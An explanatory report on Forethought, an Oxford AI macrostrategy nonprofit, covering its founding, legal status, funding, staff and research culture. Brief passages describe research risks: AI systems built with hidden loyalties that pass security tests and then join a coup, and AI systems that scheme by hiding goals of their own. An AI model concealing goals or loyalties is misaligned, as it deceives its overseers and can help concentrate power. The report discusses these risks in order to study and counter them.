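# Forethought: its people, leadership, legal form and funding

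## Founding, legal form and ties to Oxford

Forethought is a research nonprofit based in Oxford, England. Its staff study how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people at most intellectual work), especially if it arrives quickly. Their field, AI macrostrategy, covers the largest strategic questions that advanced AI raises for society rather than the engineering of particular systems. Much of the work starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI capability that could follow once AI does the work of AI researchers, since each improvement would then speed up the next. Forethought writes in *About us* that it expects a century of technological progress within years once AI can replace human researchers. It expects that progress to bring problems such as new bioweapons, automated militaries and the question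 of what rights to give digital minds.

Forethought grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the work that does the most good. Its founders came from that movement, as did the charity that housed it until early 2025.

### The launch

Four people founded Forethought: Max Dalton, who leads it; William MacAskill, a philosopher who had already cofounded several of effective altruism's main institutions; Tom Davidson, a researcher on the speed of AI progress; and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who runs operations. Forethought began work in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025 with an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish.

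In that announcement, Forethought said it had grown out of many shared documents and then a series of seminars. The cofounders thought AI would most likely automate the bulk of AI research within two to eight years, and that society was unprepared. They proposed to work on problems an intelligence explosion would bring besides the familiar ones of uncontrolled AI and engineered pandemics, such as how to govern new weapons of mass destruction and how to keep an automated military from becoming a dictator's tool. They also wanted to ask how the world could reach a near-best future, whereas most earlier work had aimed only at avoiding catastrophe. Part of that task was to describe "viatopia", their term for a state of the world very likely to lead to a very good one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a long paper published the same day, made the case for some of this.

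The cofounders planned to keep Forethought small and grow it slowly, hiring from the handful of people with the best record on hard questions about AI futures. They wanted it to take up ideas that sounded strange, so long as they were plausible and important. They also intended it to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and to leave direct work with policymakers to others. Forethought has since loosened this last plan. Its *About us* page now lists policymakers and the general public among those it shares results with, and according to its *Careers* page, one staff member works on putting the research into practice, which includes helping think tanks draft legislation.

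### Two organisations with one name

The name can be confusing because MacAskill had used it before. His *Nonprofits* lists him as director of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research from 2018 to 2024. The Foundation ran fellowship programmes and promoted academic work on how to use scarce resources to improve the world as much as possible. It was especially interested in effects on the very long-run future and did not focus on AI in particular. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research*, records £278,488 for the academic work. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, is now called Coefficient Giving.

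In a footnote to the launch announcement, the cofounders apologised for the confusion caused by the similar names. They wrote that they had considered about 500 names without finding one they liked better, and that they had built the new project out of the old Foundation to help get operations started. When a reader asked whether the Foundation still existed, Sidhu-Brar replied that in most relevant senses it did not, because the team was new, the old programmes and public presence had ended, and the remaining continuity was mainly legal and administrative. The EA Forum wiki's *Forethought Foundation* entry, last edited in January 2026, states that the Foundation shut down in 2024 and should not be confused with Forethought Research.

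What the legal continuity consisted of becomes clear from the accounts of a third body. Neither the Foundation nor Forethought in its first months was a legal entity of its own. Both were projects of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), an Oxford charity that acted as fiscal sponsor to a group of effective altruism organisations. It held their money and employed their staff, and its trustees answered for them to the regulator, while each project had its own director for day-to-day decisions. MacAskill himself sat on the charity's board until September 2023. The charity used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which is probably why the forum wiki describes the Foundation as part of that centre. (A project named the Centre for Effective Altruism went on operating inside the renamed charity, so the same trap exists twice.)

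Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) says that in November 2023 the charity's trustees decided to move every sponsored project into an independent entity, after which they expected to wind the charity down. They had spent much of the preceding year dealing with the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation had helped fund the charity, and with a Charity Commission inquiry, which eventually found that they had complied with their legal duties. The only reason they give for the break-up is that it would best serve the charity's purposes. Forethought was one of several projects to leave. The donor adviser Longview Philanthropy left in February 2024 and the Centre for the Governance of AI in November. Forethought completed its exit on 28 February 2025, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and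 Financial Statements* (2025), a month before the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Forethought changed its focus before it left Effective Ventures Foundation (UK). The charity reported that, in the year to June 2024, the project explored the transition to superintelligent AI, made it its new central focus, hired new people including an executive director, and drafted a research agenda. That year it was also still promoting new translations of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book on the ethics of the long term. Over the next eight months, still within the charity, it recruited three more team members and prepared the paper it would publish at the launch.

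Throughout this period, the charity held a single fund labelled "Forethought Foundation". The fund contained £277,259 on 1 July 2024. Over the next year it received £256,786 and paid out £380,550, leaving £153,495 with the charity on 30 June 2025, four months after the separation. The accounts for that year still use the fund's old description, which refers to global priorities research and the promotion of effective altruism, although the trustees' narrative for the same year is entirely about superintelligence.

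Sidhu-Brar's description is accurate but slightly understates the connection between the Foundation and Forethought. The host's trustees treated them as a single project that changed direction, and the decision to change came in the Foundation's last year. For most purposes, the two should still be treated as separate, because they had different programmes and largely different people. Anything written about "Forethought" before mid-2024 almost certainly refers to the Foundation.

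### The company

Two months before the exit, the project acquired a company to move into. This is how Companies House's *Company Overview for Forethought Research*, the entry on the UK's official register of companies, stood on 13 March 2026:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered name | Forethought Research |
| Company number | 16156175 |
| Type | Private company limited by guarantee, without share capital, exempt from using "Limited" in its name |
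| Incorporated | 30 December 2024 |
| Status | Active |
| Registered office | Third Floor, 20 Old Bailey, London EC4M 7AN |
| Nature of business | Non-trading company (code 74990) |
| First confirmation statement | Due 12 January 2026; overdue |
| First accounts | Period to 31 December 2025; due 30 September 2026 |

Forethought's *Privacy policy* (2025) gives the same name, number and address, which confirms that this is the company behind the website. The policy dates from February 2025, the month the project left its host.

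A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails; the Council on Foundations' *Nonprofit Law in England & Wales* gives £1 as a typical figure. The company is a legal person, so it can employ people and sign contracts in its own name. Because there are no shares, nobody can own, sell or inherit part of Forethought, and founding it gave the four cofounders no stake in its assets. Forethought is also exempt from using "Limited" in its name. UK law allows this exemption to charities, and to guarantee companies with purposes such as science or education whose articles (the company's constitution) forbid dividends, commit all income to those purposes, and pass any remaining assets to a similar body on closure.

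In a company of this kind, the members can appoint and remove the directors, who are legally responsible for running it. The membership may be broad, or it may consist only of the directors, in which case the board in effect answers to itself. Both arrangements are common among nonprofits, and neither Forethought's legal form nor its job titles settle which one it has. Dalton's job title on the website is "Director", but that does not by itself make him a director in company law. The *About us* page lists staff, affiliates and fellows, but no board.

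The March 2026 entry gives the business code as "non-trading company" and shows an overdue confirmation statement, which both look odd for a working research organisation. Whoever registers a company picks the code, and in December 2024 this one had no activity yet because the staff and money were still with Effective Ventures. A nonprofit that sells nothing may also choose that code deliberately. The confirmation statement, a yearly filing in which a company checks that its registered details are right, was two months late. This is a clerical lapse, though legally an offence, and it may explain why the code was not updated, since companies usually correct an outdated code when they file the statement. Neither detail suggests that the organisation was inactive, as it was publishing and recruiting throughout.

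Forethought is not a UK charity, and the Charity Commission's register appears to have no entry for Forethought Research. In November 2025, in the comments on Forethought's fundraising post *Forethought has room for more funding*, Sidhu-Brar said that it was a not-for-profit company, that it had not become a charity partly because of the administrative cost, and that it might still become one later. In the United States it has a status equivalent to a tax-exempt charity's, which matters mostly for fundraising.

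This is a legal difference, not just unfinished paperwork. According to the Council on Foundations guide, a charity with more than £5,000 of yearly income must in general register with the Commission. If a company of Forethought's size can properly stay off the register, the purposes in its articles are presumably not exclusively charitable. The heading "Charity" on Giving What We Can's *Forethought* page, part of a platform that passes on donations, can therefore mislead. So can the reference in Forethought's own privacy policy to people who apply to be a "trustee", the usual word for a member of a charity's board. By contrast, when 80,000 Hours left the same host, it set up a nonprofit company for its services and a registered charity to handle donations, each with its own board (80,000 Hours, 2025).

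### Oxford and Berkeley

Forethought's firmest tie to Oxford is its office there. It describes itself as based in Oxford, although its registered address is in London. Staff who live within reach come in on Tuesdays for seminars and open-ended discussion. Forethought tells applicants that those further away should ideally visit about once a quarter and join seminars by video, which for people on the US west coast means being free at eight in the morning once or twice a week. Forethought has a second office in Berkeley, California, inside Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, and also allows remote work.

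Forethought's ties to the University of Oxford are looser and consist of links with individual researchers. MacAskill was a senior research fellow at the university's Global Priorities Institute from 2017 to 2025, which overlapped with Forethought's first year. Forethought also lists Oxford researchers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, among its collaborators, an arrangement that needs no agreement between the institutions. Its other collaborators include people at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

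Forethought's launch announcement names the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a model, along with Open Philanthropy's former Worldview Investigations team. The institute, which closed in April 2024, used mathematics, philosophy and social science to study big-picture questions about humanity's prospects. The Open Philanthropy team wrote long reports on questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. Forethought's *Donate* page adds the university's Global Priorities Institute, which closed in 2025 and used mainly philosophy and economics to study how people and institutions can do the most good. The page gives the loss of all three as one reason to donate. Both university institutes shared premises at Trajan House, on Mill Street in Oxford, with Effective Ventures, the charity to which Forethought then belonged.

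Forethought's researchers work for an independent company rather than a university institute. Neither its company record nor its own account of its structure mentions a formal link with the university. It did adopt the older institutes' way of working, with a small team studying very large questions and a lot of time for seminars.

### What a company register discloses

Leaving Effective Ventures made Forethought harder to follow from outside. Effective Ventures, as a large charity, publishes audited accounts, and these showed what Forethought's fund took in and spent each year. UK law lets a small company like Forethought leave its income statement out of its public filing, so its first accounts need to include little more than a balance sheet and the average number of employees. The company register also lists the directors and anyone who holds more than a quarter of the members' votes.

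Company filings do not name donors. The launch announcement mentions two wealthy individuals who were then funding the organisation but does not name them, and company law does not require Forethought to disclose more. The register lists the directors, who have the legal power to choose the research topics, but it does not show whether they do so or leave the choice to staff.

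## Staff, roles and backgrounds

On 22 November 2026, Forethought listed fourteen team members, nine of them in research posts. All four cofounders were still on the list.

| Name | Role | Earlier post |
|---|---|---|
| Max Dalton | Director | Executive director, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Amrit Sidhu-Brar | Director of Operations | Director of operations, Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Lexi Scholefield | Chief of Staff | None given |
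| Stefan Torges | Head of Strategic Initiatives | Head of fellowship, Non-Trivial; managing director, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Jessica McCurdy | Head of Foundry | Director of community growth, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Tom Davidson | Senior Research Fellow | Senior research fellow, Open Philanthropy; research scientist, UK AI Security Institute |
| William MacAskill | Senior Research Fellow | Associate professor of moral philosophy, University of Oxford |
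| Mia Taylor | Research Fellow | Interim research director, Center on Long-Term Risk |
| Linch Zhang | Research Fellow | Researcher, Rethink Priorities |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | Research Fellow | Not established |
| Hazel Browne | Research Fellow | Researcher and grantmaker, Coefficient Giving |
| James Tillman | Research Fellow | Software engineer |
| Rose Hadshar | Researcher | Contract researcher on AI governance |
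| John Bridge | Researcher | Winter fellow, Centre for the Governance of AI |

The titles "researcher" and "research fellow" don't reliably indicate rank. Hadshar, who has published with Forethought since 2024, is a researcher, while Zhang, who was still a visiting scholar in May 2026, is a research fellow.

### The four cofounders

Dalton was previously executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups. According to Forethought's *Max Dalton*, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then took a master's in economics, specialising in technological change. Much of Forethought's research is on a similar subject, but a large part of his job is managing people. In autumn 2025, a research fellow six weeks into the job wrote in a comment on *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)* that he managed most people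 there.

Sidhu-Brar handles nearly all of Forethought's other operations. In July 2026 Forethought advertised a second post in his team in *Operations Associate / Manager*; until then he had been its only member. The work covers finance, hiring, compliance, IT, visas, quarterly research retreats and a recently renovated office for fifteen people in Trajan House, the building Effective Ventures had used. Sidhu-Brar had by then spent about six years in AI safety operations. He was previously director of operations at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit that aims to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. According to Forethought's page *Amrit Sidhu-Brar*, he has also helped several charities set up their operations. Forethought hoped to make an offer for the new post in early October, but the November list has nobody in that post.

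MacAskill has no management title. He was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024, according to *William MacAskill*, his profile on The Org, a website of organisation charts. In 2009 he cofounded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He then cofounded 80,000 Hours in 2011, the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 and, later, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. His books before Forethought include *Doing Good Better* and *Moral Uncertainty*.

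MacAskill's current work includes two series. *Better Futures*, from August 2025, is about how the world could reach a near-best future, a question the cofounders raised at the launch. The second, from January 2026, is about an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. It includes an essay on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion and another, written with Hadshar, on AGI and world government. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists this work alongside more purely philosophical work. He often writes with colleagues, including Davidson, Hadshar, Taylor and Moorhouse.

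Davidson specialises in how fast AI could improve, and he wrote a series of reports on when advanced AI might arrive and whether it could cause explosive economic growth. According to Forethought's profile, *Tom Davidson*, he has a master's in physics and philosophy from Oxford and previously worked at Open Philanthropy, the British government's AI Security Institute and a startup, where he was a data scientist.

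One of his main papers at Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), examines whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding itself up without additional chips. The obvious obstacle is that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Davidson and his coauthor Daniel Eth looked at how quickly research effort has improved algorithms in the past and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome this. They also thought researchers could find ways around two practical constraints, the months it takes to train a new system from scratch and the large amount of computing power that experiments need. In September 2026, Davidson published an article on another constraint, the supply of data, which he expects to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

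His other main subject is how AI could help people seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, written with Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, starts from the fact that anyone planning a coup has needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises three ways AI could remove that protection. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, so that a military robot, for example, passes its security tests and takes part in a coup once deployed. Or senior people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. The proposed remedies include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and having governments buy critical systems from several independent providers.

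In 2026 Davidson also began writing about how AI systems should behave. In March he and MacAskill argued that the character that companies give their AI matters a great deal, and in October he published an article on hard cases.

### The early researchers

Hadshar wrote her first paper for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, with Davidson. It appeared in December 2024, three months before the public launch. Before that, she was a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute and then, for three years, a contract researcher for Open Philanthropy and Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. Much of the work listed on Forethought's *Rose Hadshar* page is joint. Besides the paper on coups, she wrote *The Industrial Explosion* with Davidson. She also worked with MacAskill on a study of Intelsat, the international body set up to run communications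 satellites, as a model for governing AGI.

Much of this work concerns power, a subject she has also addressed for a wider audience. She wrote an article on extreme power concentration for the 80,000 Hours website and discussed it on the organisation's podcast. In one scenario from the interview, elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the most material comfort, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Few people object because most are getting richer.

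Fin Moorhouse, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt also did much of Forethought's early work, but they are not on the November 2026 team list.

Moorhouse studied philosophy at Cambridge, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Longview Philanthropy, and cohosts the podcast *Hear This Idea*. He and MacAskill coauthored *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the paper that accompanied the launch, and two essays of *Better Futures*. Forethought's page on him, *Fin Moorhouse*, also lists a solo paper from December 2025 on space debris and launch denial, the possibility of keeping others out of orbit. That page still called him a researcher in mid-April 2026. A page also titled *Fin Moorhouse*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for the study of the internet and society, calls him a research fellow at Forethought in connection with an event on 10 April.

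Forethought listed Lizka Vaintrob as a researcher at the end of May 2026. She has a double degree in mathematics and comparative literature from Columbia, and had previously spent about three years producing content for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism. She wrote her main early publication, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025), with Cotton-Barratt, who was an outside research consultant by April 2026. They argued for speeding up particular uses of AI that would help society cope with the rest of it. Some of these tools would improve people's judgement, some would help groups with different interests find and pursue shared goals, and others would address specific dangers. Their proposals included paying for the right data, making the tools easier to adopt and reserving computing power for their development.

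The team list shows that none of the three was on Forethought's staff team on 22 November, but it gives no reasons. Any of them may still have ties to Forethought, because the same page has separate headings for affiliates and fellows, and someone who leaves a staff post can continue as either.

Forethought has confirmed one other departure, that of Avi Parrack. In a podcast announcement in its newsletter, *ForeWord*, on 10 November 2026, it wrote that he "was a researcher at Forethought" and had worked on AI, space expansion and governance. He had come back to discuss with Davidson whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to shut rivals out of space.

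### Growth since the launch

Forethought appears to have had a team of about seven in early 2025, counting the four cofounders and the three people recruited in the eight months before it left Effective Ventures. It counted fifteen staff in July 2026, roughly twice as many, and was no larger in November. It is still small, as the cofounders intended, but the plan to stay small has become less firm. The July advertisement describes one future in which Forethought keeps its size and others in which it expands its research, helps to run new organisations, or spends far more on computing power for automated research.

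Most of the newcomers do research. In late 2025 Forethought expected to hire at least three researchers, and a year later it had five research fellows below the senior rank. The first of them was probably Taylor, who was already there in autumn 2025. She has a degree in mathematics and computer science and, according to Forethought's *Mia Taylor*, spent three years at the Center on Long-Term Risk. In early 2026 she and MacAskill published an argument against the common view that work on scenarios where advanced AI arrives soon is obviously the most influential.

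Browne had been a grantmaker and researcher. Forethought's *Hazel Browne* lists studies in mathematics at Sydney and economics at the London School of Economics and MIT. According to Forethought's *John Bridge*, Bridge was a constitutional and international lawyer in the British government before his fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he worked on risk management.

Tillman has the most unusual background for this field. He was a software engineer and, according to Forethought's *James Tillman*, holds a master's in philosophy from the Catholic University of America. His essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026) draws on both. AI systems often give better answers when they can use more computing power on a task, for instance by reasoning for longer. Tillman distinguishes between systems that stop improving once they use more computing power per task than they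 did in training and systems that keep improving well past that point. Early reasoning models seem to have been of the first kind, and he thinks companies began to master the second only within the past year. If he is right, a company can put an enormous amount of computing power into one important problem without paying to train at that scale, and it becomes much harder to test for the most dangerous things a system can do.

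Forethought has also taken on visiting scholars, after considering a programme for visiting fellows in late 2025. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy graduate who writes the blog *Bentham's Bulldog*, visited from February to July 2026, according to Forethought's *Matthew Adelstein*. Tamera Lanham, a visiting scholar in June, had been on the alignment team at the AI company Anthropic. Forethought's *Tamera Lanham* describes her work there on whether the reasoning an AI system writes out reflects how it reaches its answers, and on how people can supervise systems on tasks too hard for them to check unaided. Zhang was a visiting scholar before becoming a research fellow, so the arrangement can lead to a job.

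### Strategic initiatives and Foundry

Two of the newer posts exist to put the research into practice. Stefan Torges has been head of strategic initiatives since at least November 2025. He previously ran the fellowship at Non-Trivial and was managing director of Macroscopic Ventures, where he oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants, according to Forethought's *Stefan Torges*. He also launched a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

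His title is vague, but he is most likely the staff member who puts the research into practice. Forethought told applicants in August 2026 that this employee works with think tanks, comments on leading AI companies' policies, and works with those companies on technical methods of auditing for secret loyalties, the danger described in the paper on coups.

The team page lists McCurdy as Head of Foundry but doesn't explain the title. It probably refers to the incubation programme that Forethought's July advertisement said it would pilot later in 2026, which would recruit people to found projects based on its research and equip them to do so. The name fits such a programme, as does McCurdy's experience. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Jessica McCurdy*, she led the centre's work on the growth of the movement, and before that its support for university groups.

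Forethought already had a list of projects for such founders, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which MacAskill and Moorhouse published in March 2026. They ordered it roughly by how enthusiastic they were about each project. The first was an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, including whether they reason honestly and refuse the right requests. It would hold developers to the standards they have published for their own systems. Forethought was itself working on this and on the governance of space. An incubator would let Forethought pass such projects to people who want to run them and keep its research team small.

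### Where the staff came from

Most of the team has worked in effective altruism or for grantmakers close to it. These totals are based on the biographies of thirteen of the fourteen team members, excluding Stein-Perlman. People with varied careers are counted more than once.

| Earlier work | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism organisations | 7 | Dalton, MacAskill, McCurdy, Sidhu-Brar, Taylor, Torges, Zhang |
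| Grantmakers | 4 | Browne, Davidson, Torges, Zhang |
| Industry | 3 | Davidson, Tillman, Zhang |
| Universities | 2 | Hadshar, MacAskill |
| Government | 2 | Bridge, Davidson |

The first two rows together cover nine people, or ten if Hadshar's contract work for Open Philanthropy counts. Of the other three, Scholefield has no earlier job listed; Forethought's *Lexi Scholefield* mentions only a degree in mathematics and philosophy from Oxford. Bridge held his fellowship at a centre that, like Forethought, used to belong to Effective Ventures. Tillman is the only person with a stated career and no visible connection to this network. Three of the thirteen have worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

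This concentration is unsurprising given the cofounders' hiring plan, since effective altruism funded much of the early work on AI futures. But it leaves a gap in experience, as none of the thirteen has a biography that mentions AI research at a company. Zhang worked at Google, but as a software engineer. Lanham did have that experience, but as a visitor. Forethought seems aware of the gap, as it told applicants in 2026 that it would like to hire technical people who think about what future AI systems might look like inside.

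Philosophy is the most common background. Six of the thirteen studied or taught it, often alongside something else. Five have a connection with the University of Oxford. Dalton, Davidson and Scholefield studied there, MacAskill taught there, and Hadshar worked at one of its institutes.

These biographies are only a few lines long and rarely give dates, so it is hard to tell when anyone joined. MacAskill's does not mention the Forethought Foundation, and Dalton's omits his work as an executive coach, which appears in the July advertisement. Hadshar's omits her 2024 review of the evidence that AI systems might seek power against human wishes. GreaterWrong's *rosehadshar*, an index of her forum posts, shows that the review appeared with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI.

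Staff members' current outside roles matter more than their old jobs. Davidson says on his personal website, *Tom Davidson*, that he is on the board of Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI. His Forethought biography leaves this out, although his colleagues use Epoch's work. Tillman's November essay, for example, relies on Epoch's data to claim that AI progress has sped up. Nothing about the arrangement is improper, but someone who read only Forethought's site would not learn of it. Forethought was more open about Zhang. In May 2026 its page *Linch Zhang* stated that he was also a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future.

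## Management and research culture, as staff describe them

Most of what is publicly known about working at Forethought comes from one online discussion in autumn 2025. Forethought was hiring researchers, and Dalton asked Lizka Vaintrob, then a researcher there, to draft a note about the jobs for the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. She warned him that her version would be idiosyncratic and would include criticism, and he encouraged her to go ahead. Her post was titled *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought (maybe)*, and Dalton, MacAskill, Davidson, Hadshar, Moorhouse and Taylor replied to it. Forethought had nine people at the time, six of them researchers, so apparently the whole research team took part.

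The post was still a job advertisement, and it mentioned a bounty of up to £10,000 for referring a successful candidate. Dalton commented on a partial first draft and confirmed that it did not misrepresent the organisation. Vaintrob wrote the next draft without input from colleagues, then made some edits after comments from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a frequent collaborator. Everyone who replied knew that their manager would read the thread. This makes the praise somewhat less reliable, including Hadshar's comment that it was her favourite job ever and MacAskill's that he had been happier in his work than in any other job. The complaints are better evidence, because staff had good reason to leave them out. Taylor wrote her list of likes and dislikes before reading Vaintrob's post closely, so where the two match, she was probably not just agreeing with a colleague.

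Nobody who has left Forethought seems to have published an account of working there. Vaintrob and Moorhouse wrote theirs while still on the staff, and former researcher Avi Parrack's later podcast was about rocket launches. The record has no account from anyone who had a bad experience in the job.

### How researchers choose their work

That autumn, Forethought was recruiting at two levels. According to its job listing, *(Senior) Research Fellow*, senior research fellows lead their own projects and may lead a small team. Research fellows start by working with a senior colleague on a topic that interests both, and spend 20–50% of their time on their own research directions. Forethought expected some of them to develop a full agenda quickly and others to stay in a more collaborative role. The usual UK salary was £130,000–£150,000 for senior fellows and £80,000–£105,000 for research fellows,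 with slightly higher pay in Berkeley.

Dalton was to manage new hires at both levels and meet each of them weekly. Taylor, six weeks into the job, wrote that he gave her systematic feedback every week on what she had done well and what she could improve, and that he asked for feedback on himself. According to Vaintrob, Dalton helped her get unstuck, pushed her to turn messy diagrams into documents other people could read, and gave her advice on her sleep schedule.

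He seems to have had little say in what she studied. She had once worried so much about whether ideas were in scope that they agreed she would work on whatever seemed important, and he would tell her if she strayed too far. He had not yet needed to. When she first joined, she spent more of her time on projects that other people suggested. By autumn 2025 she chose basically all of her projects herself, though she still felt drawn towards work she thought her colleagues would approve of, and sometimes asked Dalton to help her resist that pull.

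Fin Moorhouse, who posts as finm, described the team's shared agenda as a list of questions that they more or less agree somebody at Forethought should work on. He thought people who have clear opinions about what matters and can defend them in good faith were scarcer than people to write up ideas. He also found the freedom uncomfortable, because a researcher who may work on the most important question in the field has no excuse for working on anything else. The job also doesn't train people for a particular career the way a doctorate or a junior engineering post does, although he had learned a lot from senior colleagues.

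Officially, Forethought has no house views, and staff may publish things their colleagues strongly disagree with. Vaintrob's account suggests this holds in daily work. She left comments such as "This breakdown feels pretty fake to me" on drafts by more senior people, and only occasionally remembered how odd that would look elsewhere. Forethought's standing *Expression of interest* form for potential applicants describes the intended tone as "kind but spicy".

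Staff disagree more about how hard to chase impact. Rose Hadshar worried that Forethought leaned too heavily on effective altruism's habit of always asking what would do the most good. She thought this could kill curiosity, and that people might end up serving a psychological need to have an impact instead of looking at the situation as it is. She added that some colleagues wanted more of this pressure, because most work on AI futures is poor and it is easy to spend time on interesting but pointless questions. Vaintrob's view was closer to Hadshar's. She thought the team too often looked for problems it could solve when it should have stayed confused for longer and tried to understand what was happening.

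Vaintrob also warned that Forethought was probably the wrong place for entirely blue-sky research. Davidson disagreed in *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments. He wrote that he would be very excited for people doing such research to apply, because high-impact work sometimes looks unpromising at the start. An applicant could thus get different answers from two people who sat through the same meetings, as one would expect where there are few written rules and each researcher negotiates separately with the same manager.

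### The working week

Forethought encourages staff to keep most days clear for concentrated work, apart from the Tuesday seminars. At a seminar, the team might work through something confusing on a whiteboard, all comment on an unfinished draft at the same time, or hear a talk by an outside researcher. The job listing calls the seminars optional, but Vaintrob counted them, along with weekly team meetings, among the things Forethought asks of its staff. The organisation has also tried "themes", periods of a few weeks in which it encouraged people to publish quickly, for example, or to meet more visitors. Forethought says most staff work about 40 hours a week and a minority choose to work more.

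Forethought's terms for people outside Oxford, which include quarterly visits and seminars by video, are negotiable for the right candidate, but they don't solve the problem of distance. Taylor was the only full-time staff member in the San Francisco Bay Area in autumn 2025 and found it a bit lonely. She and her colleagues had travelled to see each other and were in the same place for most of her first six weeks, but she did not expect that to last, and she told applicants who would not move to Oxford to take this into account. Later hiring may have eased the problem, though Forethought's team list does not show who works where.

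### A narrow range of views

Three researchers complained that the team's views were too similar. Vaintrob found its range of worldviews too narrow, and Taylor worried that it was a bit of an echo chamber. Hadshar described six researchers with "fairly correlated views" and wrote that they were, of course, totally failing in their aspiration to get the world to handle superintelligence sensibly.

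Vaintrob, who went into the most detail, thought much of Forethought's work rested on ideas adopted from a small group of outside thinkers. She named the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and, by first name only, Buck and Ryan, evidently Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. She worried that researchers who borrow several models may not notice that the models rest on assumptions they would reject, or that the models do not fit together.

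Her example was making deals with AI systems that might be scheming (hiding goals of their own). Such a deal requires the other party to be fairly unified, have stable goals and respond to incentives, and future AI systems may not be like that. Game theory often fails to predict what a state or a large bureaucracy will do, because the groups within it want different things, and she expected it to fail similarly with AI. She also noticed that colleagues tended to judge outcomes by how well off individuals are, and to describe motives with something like a utility function (a numerical score that an agent tries to maximise), when they could have started from rights, virtues or relationships.

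Dalton agreed that most of the team, apart from Vaintrob, had views somewhat similar to those of the three men, but he thought this was mostly not the result of deference. He also agreed that the team tended to think in terms of welfare by default, though it often did not endorse this on reflection. He added that the team's training was more varied than she suggested, and included history, computer science and experimental work on machine learning.

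Outsiders can't easily tell whether people share a view because they deferred to others or because they reasoned their way to it. Agreement among five people is better evidence for a conclusion if they reached it independently. But Dalton's answer is only about where the shared views came from. If those views are wrong, most of Forethought's output is wrong in the same direction, even if each researcher arrived at them honestly.

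MacAskill gave a longer list of things the team disagrees about. It includes how likely AI is to take over, whether to pause AI development, whether deals with AI systems make sense, what rights they should have, whether his own *Better Futures* approach is completely misguided, and whether there are objective moral truths. The team also disagrees about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose control of their institutions as AI takes over the work, without any coup or revolt. One team member, writing under the launch announcement, had described Moorhouse and Davidson as pretty worried about this but was less convinced, partly because people would see it coming and act.

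These are real disagreements, but they are compatible with Vaintrob's complaint. People can argue about whether to bargain with AI systems while all assuming that there will be distinct systems to bargain with. She wanted more doubt about such shared assumptions, including some that she thought were implicit in the field's ordinary terms, such as "alignment" and "an AI".

Commenters then discussed how far a new colleague's views could be from the consensus. One thought that hiring people who regard AI as a "normal technology", whose effects depend mainly on how society deploys it, would be frustrating and unproductive, although a week's visit might be very useful. Vaintrob did not want people firmly attached to any single perspective, and guessed that projects assuming AI will not change the world much were out of scope. Another commenter disagreed about the scope, because someone who held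 that assumption could work on the governance of space or write up the case against large changes. A commenter who had drawn up a shortlist of possible recruits said it included someone who does not believe in an intelligence explosion at all. The same commenter suggested judging candidates by whether they and the team would be much more valuable together than the sum of their separate values.

The team hoped that the hiring round would help. The listed criteria for research fellows include a record of becoming obsessed with a project and doing it well, in research or another field, and Vaintrob stressed that applicants needed no credentials. Moorhouse hoped for people from law, economics, physics, political science and machine learning. MacAskill wanted people immersed in empirical detail, in the way the energy historian Vaclav Smil is, and called this a gap in the team and in his own skills.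 Hadshar most wanted a researcher who knew the subject well and thought Forethought was "kind of wrong".

A year later, the results look mixed. The newcomers included a former government lawyer and a software engineer, but nobody known to have done research at an AI company, and professional background is only a rough guide to opinion. Dalton pointed out in 2025 that Vaintrob supplied some of the variety she was asking for, but Vaintrob is no longer on the team list.

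### Little feedback from reality

Taylor had done experimental research before joining, and she missed it. With experiments, a researcher learns fairly soon whether part of the work is any good. At Forethought, she sometimes felt the team was "just writing in Google Docs" with no clear prospect of progress. She still thought the work could be important and that the leadership was trying to deal with the problem.

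Dalton's comment partly answers this. Torges had recently joined to turn papers into action, though Dalton admitted that this work was at an early stage and might not succeed. Success would show that the research is being used, but not that it is correct, because an AI company can adopt a recommendation that rests on a mistake.

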